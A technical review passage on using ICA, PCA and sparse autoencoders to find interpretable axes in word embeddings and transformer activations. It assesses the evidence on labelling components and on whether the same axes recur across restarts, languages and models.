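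To check whether the measure tracks meaning, Oyama and colleagues took 100 components and asked GPT-4o mini whether each one's top words were more closely related to those of a strongly correlated component or a weakly correlated one. The model chose the most strongly correlated component 69% of the time and the weakly correlated one 27%, and was undecided in the rest. With the fifth most correlated component instead, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. The highest correlations are therefore the most informative about meaning.

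They then mapped the 150 components with the best intrusion scores as a maximum spanning tree, which links all the components without loops and maximises the total correlation along its links. On this tree, [spacecraft], [aircraft] and [ship] are neighbours, as are [license], [windows] and [cpu]. Every component must have at least one link, so some links may join components with little in common.

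For a more demanding test, Oyama and colleagues used a second tree covering all 300 components. They divided it into 20 groups and averaged the components in each, which reduced each word to 20 numbers. The average correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.23, compared with 0.17 both for random groups and for the same procedure on principal components. With 100 groups, the advantage over random groups fell to 0.02.

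Not every component has this kind of meaning. One had "s", "and", "was", "in" and "by" as its top words, and its values rose with word frequency. The 2023 study found no pronounced effect of frequency on its ICA axes, although frequent words appeared many times in the sample used to fit them.

### Splitting a cosine into shared meanings

The cosine between two words is a single number and gives no reason for the similarity. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, break it into parts. They scale each word's ICA vector ŝ to length 1, so that the cosine is a sum over the components:

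cos(a, b) = ŝₐ₁ŝ_b₁ + ŝₐ₂ŝ_b₂ + … + ŝₐ_dŝ_b_d

In 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine similarity of 0.485. This is the sum of the products of their normalized values on each component. On the ICA component labeled [spectrum], their values are 0.535 and 0.554, and the product, 0.296, makes up 61% of the total. The next largest product is 0.030, from [chemistry]. PCA gives the same total, as would any set of perpendicular axes, but spreads it over many small products. When Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the largest products, ICA also gave better results than PCA across 8 similarity tests and 30 analogy tests.

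The fourth largest term in the similarity score for "ultraviolet" and "light" comes from the [boxing] component, where "light" has a value of 0.230, presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. All the senses of a word share one vector, so an irrelevant sense can add a little to the score.

Yamagiwa and colleagues use a significance test to decide which values are large enough to interpret. If a word had no connection to a component, its value should look like a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/d, or a standard deviation of 0.058 for d = 300. The value of 0.535 for "ultraviolet" on [spectrum] is more than nine standard deviations above zero. They multiply each p-value by 300 to correct for the number of components tested, and [spectrum], [chemistry] and [space] are the three components that pass for "ultraviolet".

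Yamagiwa and colleagues test products in the same way, using the distribution of the product of two such Gaussian variables. These results are harder to interpret. [Chemistry] passes for the pair "ultraviolet" and "light", but not for "light" alone, where its value is only 0.114. They acknowledge this inconsistency. It arises because a product passes if it would be surprising when both values were noise, and one large value is enough to make it surprising. The same weakness put "melamine" among the results for China and Formula 1. Requiring each word to pass separately would be a stricter test of shared meaning.

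The cosines in this analysis are also computed from centred and whitened vectors, so they differ from those of the original embedding. In the whitened space, removing the [female] component from "woman" made its vector more similar to those of "man" and "boy", which shows that one can edit a similarity as well as explain it.

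## Fitting ICA to transformer activations and reading the components

A word embedding has one vector per word, but a transformer computes a new activation at every layer each time the word occurs, so anyone who runs ICA on a transformer must choose which activations become the rows of X. ICA on averaged BERT vectors had mostly produced components for spelling. In *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2024) instead gave Llama 3 the prompt "The meaning of the word" followed by each of 250,000 words from the model's own output, and kept the layer 8 activation of the last token. They reduced these vectors to 512 or 1,024 dimensions with PCA, then rotated them with FastICA.

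They then scaled each word's scores to length 1 and counted a component as present if its absolute value exceeded a threshold. GPT-4o gave each component a one-word name after seeing 30 words from one end of it. Among 512 components from the 70-billion-parameter model, more than 40 related to programming, more than 20 corresponded to a language, more than 15 to a kind of place, and more than 10 to particular letters at the start or end of a word. Components could also be combined. For example, the words with both the musical instrument and Russian components included "shostakovich", "prokofiev" and "balalaika".

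GPT-4o's names for the components are less reliable than the word lists. It named one component "Wikipedia", although the words this component shares with the grammar and music components, such as "übersetzung", "klavier" and "schlagzeug", are German. It named others "Nonsense" and "Connected". A language model will usually produce a name for any list of words, and Musil and Mareček did not have GPT-4o name lists from random directions or principal components for comparison.

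The fixed prompt also removes the main difference between activations and word embeddings, which is that activations depend on the preceding text. In ICA Lens (June 2026), Liu and Han instead used tokens from ordinary documents. For each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, they recorded the residual stream at one million token positions in Pile-10k, a small sample of a public training corpus.

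### Why standard FastICA struggles

Some tokens have activations far longer than the rest. If one token in 1,000 has an activation 100 times as long as the others, these few activations make up 91% of the total squared length, so they largely determine the variances that whitening equalises. They can also produce most of the heavy tails that FastICA then searches for. In real models such tokens include "attention sinks", often the first token of a text, which attention heads weight heavily whatever the text is about.

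High dimension makes the convergence test harder to pass. For each axis, the standard program computes one minus the absolute cosine between the axis's old and new directions. It stops only when the largest of these values falls below a threshold. Liu and Han use 0.0001, which means that no axis may turn by more than about 0.8° in one iteration. GPT-2 Small has 768 axes, and if a few keep turning, the whole layer fails the test. Axes would keep turning if, for example, the data were close to Gaussian in two directions, because there would be no best angle for them.

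With one million activations, standard FastICA met this rule in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers.

### The ICA Lens procedure

Liu and Han keep the FastICA algorithm but change what goes into it and when it stops:

1. Scale every activation to length 1, then centre and whiten the data.
2. Run FastICA with the log-cosh contrast, updating all the axes together. Begin with as many components as the space has dimensions.
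3. Accept the layer if every axis has settled. If some have not settled when the iterations run out, accept it anyway as long as 95% of them have, and flag the others as unstable.
4. If the layer still fails, halve the number of components and fit it again, stopping at 16.

The effect of the first and third steps on GPT-2 Small was as follows:

| | All axes must settle | 95% is enough |
|---|---|---|
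| Original activations | 2 of 12 layers | 6 of 12 layers |
| Activations scaled to length 1 | 8 of 12 layers | 10 of 12 layers |

Scaling alone therefore helped more than the looser rule alone. The two changes together also cut total iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. The looser rule allows up to 38 of the 768 components to remain unsettled, and Liu and Han avoid using those as primary evidence.

Convergence means only that the search has stopped changing the axes, so it doesn't rule out overfitting. With 1,000 activations instead of a million, the same procedure accepted 9 of the 12 layers, even though an axis can overfit 1,000 points in 768 dimensions by pointing at a single token.

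The fourth step also has a drawback. With fewer components, whitening keeps only the directions with the most variance, so ICA can't find anything that lies mainly in the others. This seems to have affected Gemma 2 2B more than GPT-2. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, but when Liu and Han later drew 47 of its components at random, the highest-numbered was 890. If every layer had kept all its components, about 60% of the sample should have had numbers above 890, so most of Gemma's layers probably ended up with 1,152 components or fewer.

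Two later releases, *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* and *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, keep the full number of components in every layer. They list 20 iterations for every GPT-2 layer and 50 for every Gemma layer, which looks like a fixed limit, and don't report whether the runs converged. The original procedure averaged 228 iterations per layer on GPT-2. In the experiments on skip-gram vectors, FastICA's axes kept improving for thousands of iterations, so some axes in the new releases may not have converged. The Gemma release also leaves out the special token that opens every text.

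Liu and Han have since released a fit for the larger Qwen 3.5 9B. ICA Lens' *Future projects* lists memory as an obstacle for models with 27 billion parameters or more, because the program loads the whole activation matrix at once.

### What normalisation discards

Scaling an activation to length 1 keeps its direction but discards its length. ICA Lens computes its scores from the scaled activations, whereas Kaiser restored the lengths after the rotation.

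Dividing each activation by its length probably loses little of the information the next layer uses, because most transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer. Length still affects later computation. Each layer adds its output to the stream, and an addition of a given size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. An edit to the scaled activation also has to be multiplied by the original length before it goes back into the model.

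Scaling can also make components depend on each other. Suppose one token has the values (1, 0) on two sources and another has (1, 1). After scaling, they become (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The first source was equally strong in both tokens, but its value is now lower in the second because another source is active there. A token with many active features tends to have a lower score on each, so scores from different tokens are not strictly comparable.

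### How much context a component needs

Liu and Han first compared the ICA axes with 32,768 random directions in each layer. The random directions had an excess kurtosis close to zero in all three models, while the ICA axes had much higher values. Directions from public sparse autoencoders fell in between. Because ICA chooses its axes for being non-Gaussian, this comparison confirms that the search worked but is not evidence that the axes mean anything.

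It helps to translate kurtosis into frequency. If a component were simply on for a share p of the tokens and off for the others, its excess kurtosis would be

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6

Liu and Han measured a kurtosis of 298 for a component that responds to the word "after" and 31 for a component for video-game discussions. If a component were either on or off, these values would mean that the first is on for about one token in 300 and the second for about one in 36. Real scores vary more smoothly, but high kurtosis mostly indicates that a component is rarely active.

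To find out what kind of text activates a component, Liu and Han introduced the effective receptive field, which measures how many tokens are needed to reproduce the activation. For each component, they took its strongest example and all others of the same sign that were at least half as strong, typically around 20 in total. For each example, they ran the model on the target token alone, then on the target and the token before it, and so on, up to 11 tokens. They recorded the shortest length at which the component was again among the 15 strongest at the target token and had its original sign. The effective receptive field is the average of these lengths, counting an example as 11 if no length met these criteria.

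The component for "after" has a receptive field of 1.0, so the word alone is enough to activate it. The receptive field is 3.2 for the video-game component and 7.7 for a component that responds when a section header repeats an earlier one. The measure is rough because cutting the text also moves the target token close to the start, where activations can be unusual. A component might therefore fail to reappear even if no relevant context is missing.

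In early layers, most components depended only on the current token or a few tokens before it, though some depended on more. Later layers had more components that depended on longer context, but still had many local ones. The components with the largest receptive fields were often most common in the middle layers.

Receptive field and excess kurtosis had a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Components that depend on broad context therefore tend to be less non-Gaussian, as expected if a topic affects many tokens and a particular word occurs only occasionally. Liu and Han suggest this may explain why earlier work on sparse autoencoders found features with high kurtosis easier to interpret. Someone reading examples can see a word or short phrase in any of them but can easily miss a dependence on something ten tokens earlier. The correlation also means that a method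 that looks for the most non-Gaussian directions will tend to favour local features over contextual ones.

### Labelling random components

For their main test of whether the components were meaningful, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model, including some from the token embeddings. An annotator looked at the strongest examples on each component's dominant side and proposed a label. The annotator then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar sentences that should not, ran them through the model, and revised the label if necessary.

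These tests often gave clear results. The component for "after" scored −22.7 on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball", but only 1.5 on "through" when "through" replaced "after". (The sign is arbitrary.) The video-game component scored 21.5 on a sentence of advice to teammates, and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about a dinner.

The annotators labeled 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. Of those 127, 44 were for GPT-2, 43 for Gemma and 40 for Qwen. About two thirds of the components related to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as a letter. Others responded to an if-clause, a text about immigration policy, or a repeated name whose number goes up each time.

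A second annotator then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of sentences and scored each label out of 10. The annotator found support for 121 labels and partial support for the other six, and gave 112 labels a score of 8 or more. Some high-confidence labels were still rather inexact. The component labelled "Scientific research, Citation" responded to the full stop after a title in a list of references, and the one labelled "Water, Removed" responded only to the word "water".

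Liu and Han call the annotators experts but do not say who they were or whether they came from outside the project. The second annotator saw the first one's label, wrote the test sentences and scored the results, so the two judgements aren't independent. Sentences written to fit a label can show that the component responds to the expected text, but not what else activates it. In a stricter test, people would use the label to predict the component's scores on text someone else chose.

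More seriously, nobody labelled random directions or principal components under the same protocol, so we can't tell how much of the 95% success rate comes from ICA. Similar success has been reported for individual neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* describes an October 2026 audit by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who examined the positive and negative sides of neurons in Qwen3-32B. He estimated that about 90% had one main function and that only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose. This is not a direct comparison, because the model and protocol are different and neurons have a privileged basis. But it suggests that a careful annotator with good tools can find a description for most directions that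 a network uses.

The published annotations do contain a partial substitute for the missing control, because a few of the sampled components were almost Gaussian. Sorting all 150 by excess kurtosis gives:

| Excess kurtosis | High confidence | Medium | Low | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Above 1.2 | 126 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The annotators found a convincing label for only one of the ten components that most resembled random directions, so they were not confidently naming every direction they saw. Most random directions are close to Gaussian and would probably have been hard to label too. But ten components is a small sample, and the annotators' software displayed each component's kurtosis, which could have influenced their confidence. Principal components would have been a harder comparison, because they need not be Gaussian and Zobnin found the leading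 ones quite readable in word embeddings.

### Four occurrences of "bank"

To see how components combine, Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that uses "bank" four times. A woman deposits a check at a bank and later sits on the grassy bank of a river. The last sentence then mentions both again, "first a bank" with counters and vaults, "then a bank" of earth. The two strongest components at each occurrence in GPT-2 Small, by their labels, were:

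| Layer | First financial use | First river use | Second financial use | Second river use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | Bank or mortgage; room or place | The same | The same | The same |
| 4 | Financial; building or place | Place name; building or place | Building or place; unlabelled | Building or place; country or company |
| 8 | Financial; place or building | Water; follows "on" | Financial; follows "a" | Place or building; follows "a" |
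| 10 | Department; investment | Crouch or sit; body movement | Department; investment | Product or organisation; together or couple |

The embedding is the same in all four columns because it depends only on the token. The columns differ from the first layer on. The first river use combines components for water, posture and outdoor places, most of which come from the words before it. No single component stands for a river bank.

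The second river use has no water component in layer 8, and its five strongest components in layer 10 still include "department" and "investment". A financial meaning is reasonable here because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and the word comes just after text about counters, accounts and vaults but before "of earth". Similarly, in layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B, a component for bank accounts is the strongest for the two financial uses and the second river use.

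The separation is less clean further down the lists. In layer 8 of GPT-2, "financial" is the third strongest component for the first river use, and "water" is the fifth strongest for the second financial use. The Gemma example is harder to read because many of its strongest components are labelled only with a question mark. This is surprising, since the annotators labelled 48 of the 50 Gemma components in the audit. One possible reason is that the audit drew components at random and examined each one where it was most extreme. The strongest components in a particular sentence are not chosen at random and have more ordinary values there, so they may be harder to interpret.

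Liu and Han also followed individual components through sentences. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the component labelled "financial" stayed near zero throughout a sentence about studying at a library, but in a sentence about a bank it became active around "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". It therefore tracks a financial context, not just the word "bank". Another component rose where the text described someone going to a place for a purpose, as in "arrived at the library to study".

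### Kings and queens

Liu and Han also ran ICA on the models' token embeddings, which contain no context. In Qwen 3.5 2B, "king" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also has a strong component for women and another for the letter Q. The other strong components of "king" represent the letter K, word form and common tokens, and none of its top five represents men. "Actor" and "actress" similarly share components for acting and film, but only "actress" has a prominent gender component.

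"Father" and "mother" share a component for parents. "Father" also has a component for men, and "mother" has components for women and for birth. "Brother" and "sister" combine components for friends, parents, and sons and daughters.

The components suggest that in some pairs only the female word is marked for gender, whereas the sum king − man + woman ≈ queen treats gender as one shift that applies equally to every pair. Musil and Mareček found similar one-sided components in word embeddings. However, Liu and Han list only the top five components for each word, so "king" may have a value on the component for men that is too small to be listed. Spelling is also more prominent here than in word2vec vectors, as expected when tokens include pieces of words.

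### Treating activations like brain scans

Another group of studies borrows from the use of ICA on brain scans. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded the outputs of the MLPs, the blocks in each transformer layer that process every token separately. They treated each output coordinate as a neuron and ran FastICA on all the layers together. Each component corresponds to a "functional network", a set of neurons, possibly in many layers, whose outputs rise and fall together.

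To see whether the same sets of neurons recur across texts, the researchers pooled 100 texts from a dataset and extracted ten components as templates. They then ran ICA separately on each of 100 other texts and counted the components that matched a template. Two sets matched if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of all the distinct neurons in the two sets combined. This rule is fairly generous, since two sets of 100 neurons match if they share 34.

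Across four datasets (news, Wikipedia, mathematics and code), GPT-2 had 2,716 matches in total, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had 648, and ChatGLM3-6B had 19. Liu and colleagues think larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text are too few to find them. They may be right, but the ChatGLM3-6B results provide almost no evidence of recurring networks.

GPT-2's matches could also arise simply because the residual stream has a few extreme coordinates, which could enter many of the sets and make them overlap. Liu and colleagues' neurons are coordinates of that stream because MLP outputs go straight into it. Rotating the stream, which need not change what the model does, would also change which neurons belong to a set.

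The masking experiments give better evidence of the networks' importance. Masking certain key networks, which typically contained less than 2% of the neurons, severely reduced the models' performance. Keeping less than a tenth of the neurons, chosen by combining networks, was enough to match the original performance. But a few extreme coordinates would also be important to the model, so these results do not show that each network has its own function.

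*Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses such sets to decide which neurons to keep when shrinking a model. *FNF* (2026) uses them as a fingerprint to test whether two models belong to the same family. Both rely on canonical ICA, a spatial ICA method from brain imaging. ICA Lens treats each token as a sample and looks for components that are independent across tokens. In spatial ICA the samples are neurons, so the method finds patterns that are independent across neurons rather than the readable axes of the activation space that ICA Lens looks for. Its success in pruning or fingerprinting is therefore not evidence that such axes exist.

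### Varimax on hidden states

There is very little published evidence on varimax for transformer hidden states, though researchers in other fields use it routinely. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024), for example, describes its use in Earth science, where experts often recognise the rotated components as important factors. In the closest examples for transformers, Zhao and colleagues rotate CLIP's final embeddings and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* rotates small labelled subspaces, but neither rotates the whole hidden-state space of a language model.

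Some of the ICA results probably carry over, because the two methods are closely related on whitened data. But extreme activations would affect varimax more than ICA with log-cosh. Varimax maximises total kurtosis on whitened data, so a single axis with a kurtosis of 298, like the one for "after", would count as much as about sixty axes with a kurtosis of 5. The search might therefore sharpen a few axes for individual words at the expense of many contextual ones. Running varimax on Liu and Han's scaled activations, with and without whitening, would be a fairly easy way to test this.

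## Whether the same axes reappear across languages, models and training runs

A careful annotator can describe many directions, so a readable word list is limited evidence that an axis belongs to the model. Recurrence is a separate check. If an independently trained model has an axis with the same kind of words at its end, the axis is unlikely to be an accident of one training run or one search. It could still reflect a quirk of the text both models learned from, and recurrence doesn't show that either model uses the axis.

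An axis may fail to recur because the search ended at a different optimum, because retraining rearranged the vectors, or because the other model doesn't encode the same distinction. Rerunning the search on the same vectors tests for the first cause.

### Restarting FastICA on the same vectors

If the data are a mixture of independent non-Gaussian sources, ICA has only one correct solution, apart from the order, sign and scale of the components. Word vectors fit this description only roughly, and FastICA starts from a random rotation, so two runs can return different axes.

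*Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (Li, Matsuda and Yanaka, 2024) measures how often the same ICA components reappear. It uses 300-dimensional vectors from fastText, a successor to word2vec, for 50,000 words each in English, Japanese and Chinese. For each language, ICA was run ten times, and the 3,000 components were grouped into 300 clusters with Icasso. The quality of a cluster is the average absolute correlation among its members minus their average absolute correlation with all other components. A value near 1 means that almost the same component appeared in different runs.

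Of the 300 English clusters, 118 had a quality above 0.8, compared with 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese. Quality dropped clearly below that level, so the threshold is reasonable. Most axes from a single run are therefore not firmly reproducible, even on identical data. Some may lie in nearly Gaussian directions, and some searches may have stopped too early.

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports better stability for models that turn whole sentences into vectors. Eight runs from different starting points agreed well on average, and the study's main component was strongly correlated across runs. In two examples, however, that component depended heavily on one or two of the model's original coordinates. Such an axis is easy to find again, so its stability may not be typical.

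In Liu and Han's runs on transformer activations, a few components did not converge, and these would probably be the first to differ between restarts. Components that did converge may also differ, because two runs can converge to different optima.

### Retraining the same word embedding

Zobnin trained two fastText models on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings. Let M₁ and M₂ hold their word vectors, scaled to length 1. If the two runs give almost the same cosines, M₁M₁ᵀ ≈ M₂M₂ᵀ. Now write M₁ as UΣV₁ᵀ, its singular value decomposition. When the singular values are all different, M₁M₁ᵀ determines U and Σ up to signs, so M₂ must be close to UΣV₂ᵀ for some orthogonal V₂. Therefore

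M₂ ≈ M₁V₁V₂ᵀ

and V₁V₂ᵀ is a rotation. This is a deduction from the assumption that the cosines agree, not a direct measurement, but it fits the fact that the singular values of the two models almost coincided.

Zobnin tested which axes reappeared after retraining by taking the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis and counting how many of these words the two models shared. The models shared many more words on the leading principal components than on the original coordinates, and the leading components appeared in nearly the same order in both models. The later components, which have nearly equal variances, were not stable.

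When two directions have similar variances, a small change in the data can turn PCA's axes by a large angle. Suppose the variances are 4 and 1, and retraining introduces a covariance of 0.01 between the directions. The principal axes turn by only 0.2°. If the variances are 1.02 and 1, the same covariance turns the axes by 22.5°. With hundreds of nearly equal variances, PCA can return very different axes for two almost identical clouds of points. ICA doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't use variance to choose its axes.

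### Matching axes across seven languages

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* tests whether the same axes recur across languages. The researchers ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, each set trained on its own corpus. They then used a dictionary to pair the axes. For English and Spanish, they computed the correlation between every English axis and every Spanish axis over 11,965 translation pairs. They matched the two axes with the highest correlation, then the best remaining two, and so on.

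This procedure always finds a partner for every axis, so only the size of the correlation is evidence that two axes correspond. The dictionary covers about 5,000 distinct English words. If the axes were unrelated and their values roughly Gaussian, the largest of the 90,000 correlations would be about 0.06, though heavy tails could raise this somewhat. In the study's plots, matched ICA axes had clearly positive correlations, while most other pairs were close to zero. The pattern was much weaker for PCA.

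The best-matched axes were for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. On each of these axes, the top English words and their translations had high values in all seven languages. But the plots show only the 100 axes with the highest average correlations, so we can't judge from them how well the other 200 match.

### Translating with matched axes

The same researchers also tested the whole set of axes by using it to translate. After pairing the axes with a training dictionary, they looked up the nearest foreign vector for each of 1,500 other English words and checked whether it was a correct translation. They compared ICA with two methods that use the dictionary to fit a map from one language to the other. Least squares allows any linear map, while Procrustes finds the best orthogonal matrix. The table shows the average accuracy for Spanish, French, German, Italian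 and Russian:

| Vectors | ICA | PCA | Procrustes | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157-language collection | 19.48% | 0.92% | 84.95% | 84.72% |
| The same, randomly distorted | 18.60% | 0.64% | 18.72% | 55.28% |
| MUSE collection | 43.27% | 2.13% | 78.41% | 78.91% |
| The same, randomly distorted | 43.31% | 0.40% | 20.19% | 51.44% |

An accuracy of 19% is far above chance, since each language has 50,000 candidate words. ICA also needed much less information from the dictionary than Procrustes did. It used the dictionary only to match axes between the languages, while Procrustes used it to fit 44,850 angles. PCA almost always failed, even when its axes were matched with the dictionary in the same way.

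But Procrustes works well on the original vectors, so the word vectors of these languages must be close to rotations of each other. If every ICA axis had an exact counterpart in the other language, matching the axes should recover most of that agreement. Matching recovers less than a quarter of it for the 157-language vectors and just over half for MUSE. Whitening may account for part of the loss because it changes the cosines. Running Procrustes on the whitened vectors would separate this effect from that of mismatched axes.

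ICA performed comparably to only one supervised method, Procrustes, and only on the distorted vectors, although the researchers conclude that it was comparable to the supervised methods as a group. They distorted the vectors by multiplying each language's by a different random matrix, which they describe as mainly a rotation with some scaling. The distortion is severe, because the matrix's two Gaussian factors stretch some directions up to about twofold and almost flatten others. No rotation, including the one Procrustes fits, can undo this. Least squares can undo the distortion of the English vectors but still has to find the nearest neighbour among distorted foreign ones.

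ICA's accuracy barely changes because whitening removes any invertible linear distortion, leaving at most a rotation, so the search for non-Gaussian axes is the same problem as before. This would be true even if the languages had no axes in common. The distorted rows in effect test restarts, since the only important change is where the search begins relative to the data. On the 157-language vectors, accuracy fell from 27.20% to 22.73% for Spanish and rose from 18.93% to 19.87% for German, so restarting can change accuracy by a few percentage points.

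The same reasoning casts doubt on the researchers' claim that ICA is more accurate on MUSE because the MUSE vectors are already aligned across languages. MUSE aligns languages with linear maps, which don't affect ICA, and the accuracy was just as high after random distortion had destroyed the alignment. The two collections must differ in some other way, perhaps in their training text.

### How universal are the axes?

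The word "universal" in the study's title is too strong for these results. Li and colleagues found counterparts in another language for only about a third of the components they tested, even though they had already left out the least reproducible ones. They took the 118 most reproducible components from each of three languages and used a statistical test, with error rates set at 1%, to group components that were not independent of each other. Of the 47 resulting groups, 26 included all three languages and 21 included two, so 120 of the 354 components had a counterpart.

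Some of the matches between languages are fairly loose. The English axis with the top words "boat", "sail" and "buoy" corresponds to a Japanese axis with words for the fishing industry, fishermen and whaling. The English axis for "war", "army" and "navy" has closer matches. The Japanese axis has words for trenches, divisions and infantry, and the Chinese axis has words for cavalry, infantry and armies.

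Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar enough. Pairs of judges agreed 70% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.364. This kappa measures only how much the judges agreed with each other, though Li and colleagues interpret it as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement. Chance agreement of 53% implies that the judges gave one of the two answers about 62% of the time and the other about 38%. If all the questions were about matched axes, the judges said the axes were not similar enough in at least 38% of their answers.

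The evidence therefore supports a core of shared axes, mostly for concrete topics such as ships, religion, film and war, but not a common set of 300 axes.

### Other language models and images

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* also compares fastText with BERT. The researchers ran ICA on 100,000 BERT token vectors and paired 300 of the 768 resulting axes with the English fastText axes. The best-matched pairs included axes for first names, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers. A word's value on BERT's axis for ships and the sea depended on context. "Shore" had high values in two uses where it meant the edge of the sea, but a value near zero in "shore up".

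This result is compatible with Musil and Mareček's finding that averaged BERT vectors mostly produced components for spelling. Matching selects the BERT axes that resemble fastText's, and 468 others had no match. Components for word pieces could easily be among those 468.

For images, the researchers ran ICA separately on five models, using 100 pictures from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They took a vision transformer from CLIP as the reference and looked for its axes in the other four models. Under ICA, 276 of its axes had a partner in all four, compared with 292 under PCA. These counts again reflect how the matching works. ICA's advantage was in the correlations. Between the reference model and ResMLP-12, for example, they stood out much more clearly than PCA's.

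They then linked the images to fastText through the category names, so a picture of a king snake counted as an example of both "king" and "snake". One shared axis had high values for pictures of bottles and beer and for the words "beer", "bottle" and "wine". Some agreement between CLIP and word vectors is unsurprising because CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, but the image models ResMLP-12 and Swin-S also aligned well with fastText. Image classifiers usually learn to separate named categories, and the same category names linked the images to the words, so this alignment doesn't necessarily mean that vision and language share axes in general.

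Yamagiwa and colleagues extended the comparison to GloVe and four transformers: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160m. They collected 50,000 vectors from each transformer, ran ICA on each model separately and matched the axes by correlation. More than 100 axes had a shared meaning across all five models, while PCA produced no such set.

GloVe has 300 axes, so this is at least a third of them. Li and colleagues could reproduce a similar proportion, 118 of 300, when they restarted ICA on English fastText vectors. The two figures measure different things but are related, because an axis that changes between restarts is unlikely to match across five models. All five models learned mainly from English text, so the comparison tests whether axes depend on the type of model but not whether they depend on the language.

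### Training a sparse autoencoder twice

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose training starts from random weights, have a similar problem with restarts. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder adds up those features' directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed.

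They paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The share of such features was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, but only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

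Unshared features were less interpretable on average, but many had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automated interpretability score, which measures how well a written description predicts where a feature is active, was 0.865, yet its closest match in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10.

The overlap was also higher for older SAEs that use ReLU with a penalty on feature activations than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. More training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

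Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found higher stability in GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others, comparing only decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Stability may have been higher because the dictionary was smaller, the model and layer were different, and the matching rule was less strict.

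The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often concerned word fragments. Removing a given number of stable features harmed the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features aren't simply noise. Their directions are concentrated in a region with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, and this region was similar across runs. A classifier that could identify unstable features in one SAE from their directions worked almost as well on another SAE. Different runs therefore seem to produce different axes within roughly the same subspace, so the rotation problem recurs, but only for some of the features.

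In one remedy, which resembles Icasso, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With a variant of TopK, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

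Even these figures may be too high. Paulo and Belrose warn that SAEs started from the same random seed can look more alike than independent ones, and they suspect this happened in earlier comparisons using the public Gemma Scope collection. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights.

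ICA produced 118 reproducible clusters out of 300 in ten runs on word vectors, and Paulo and Belrose found 42% of SAE features in both of their runs on transformer activations. These figures don't show which method is more stable, because the data, the number of runs and the rules for a match all differ.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder to another model

McCann applied SAEs trained on one model to others with the same design but a different random seed, using the nine copies of Pythia-70m and a tiny transformer trained to track nested brackets. The measure was explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean.

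Without any correction, the transfer failed badly, often with negative explained variance. McCann then fitted one Procrustes rotation between the two models' activations on the same text and applied it before the SAE. The ranges below cover different points in each network:

| | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, unrotated | Negative at every internal point | −2.11 to 0.75 |
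| Explained variance, rotated | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity, unrotated | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
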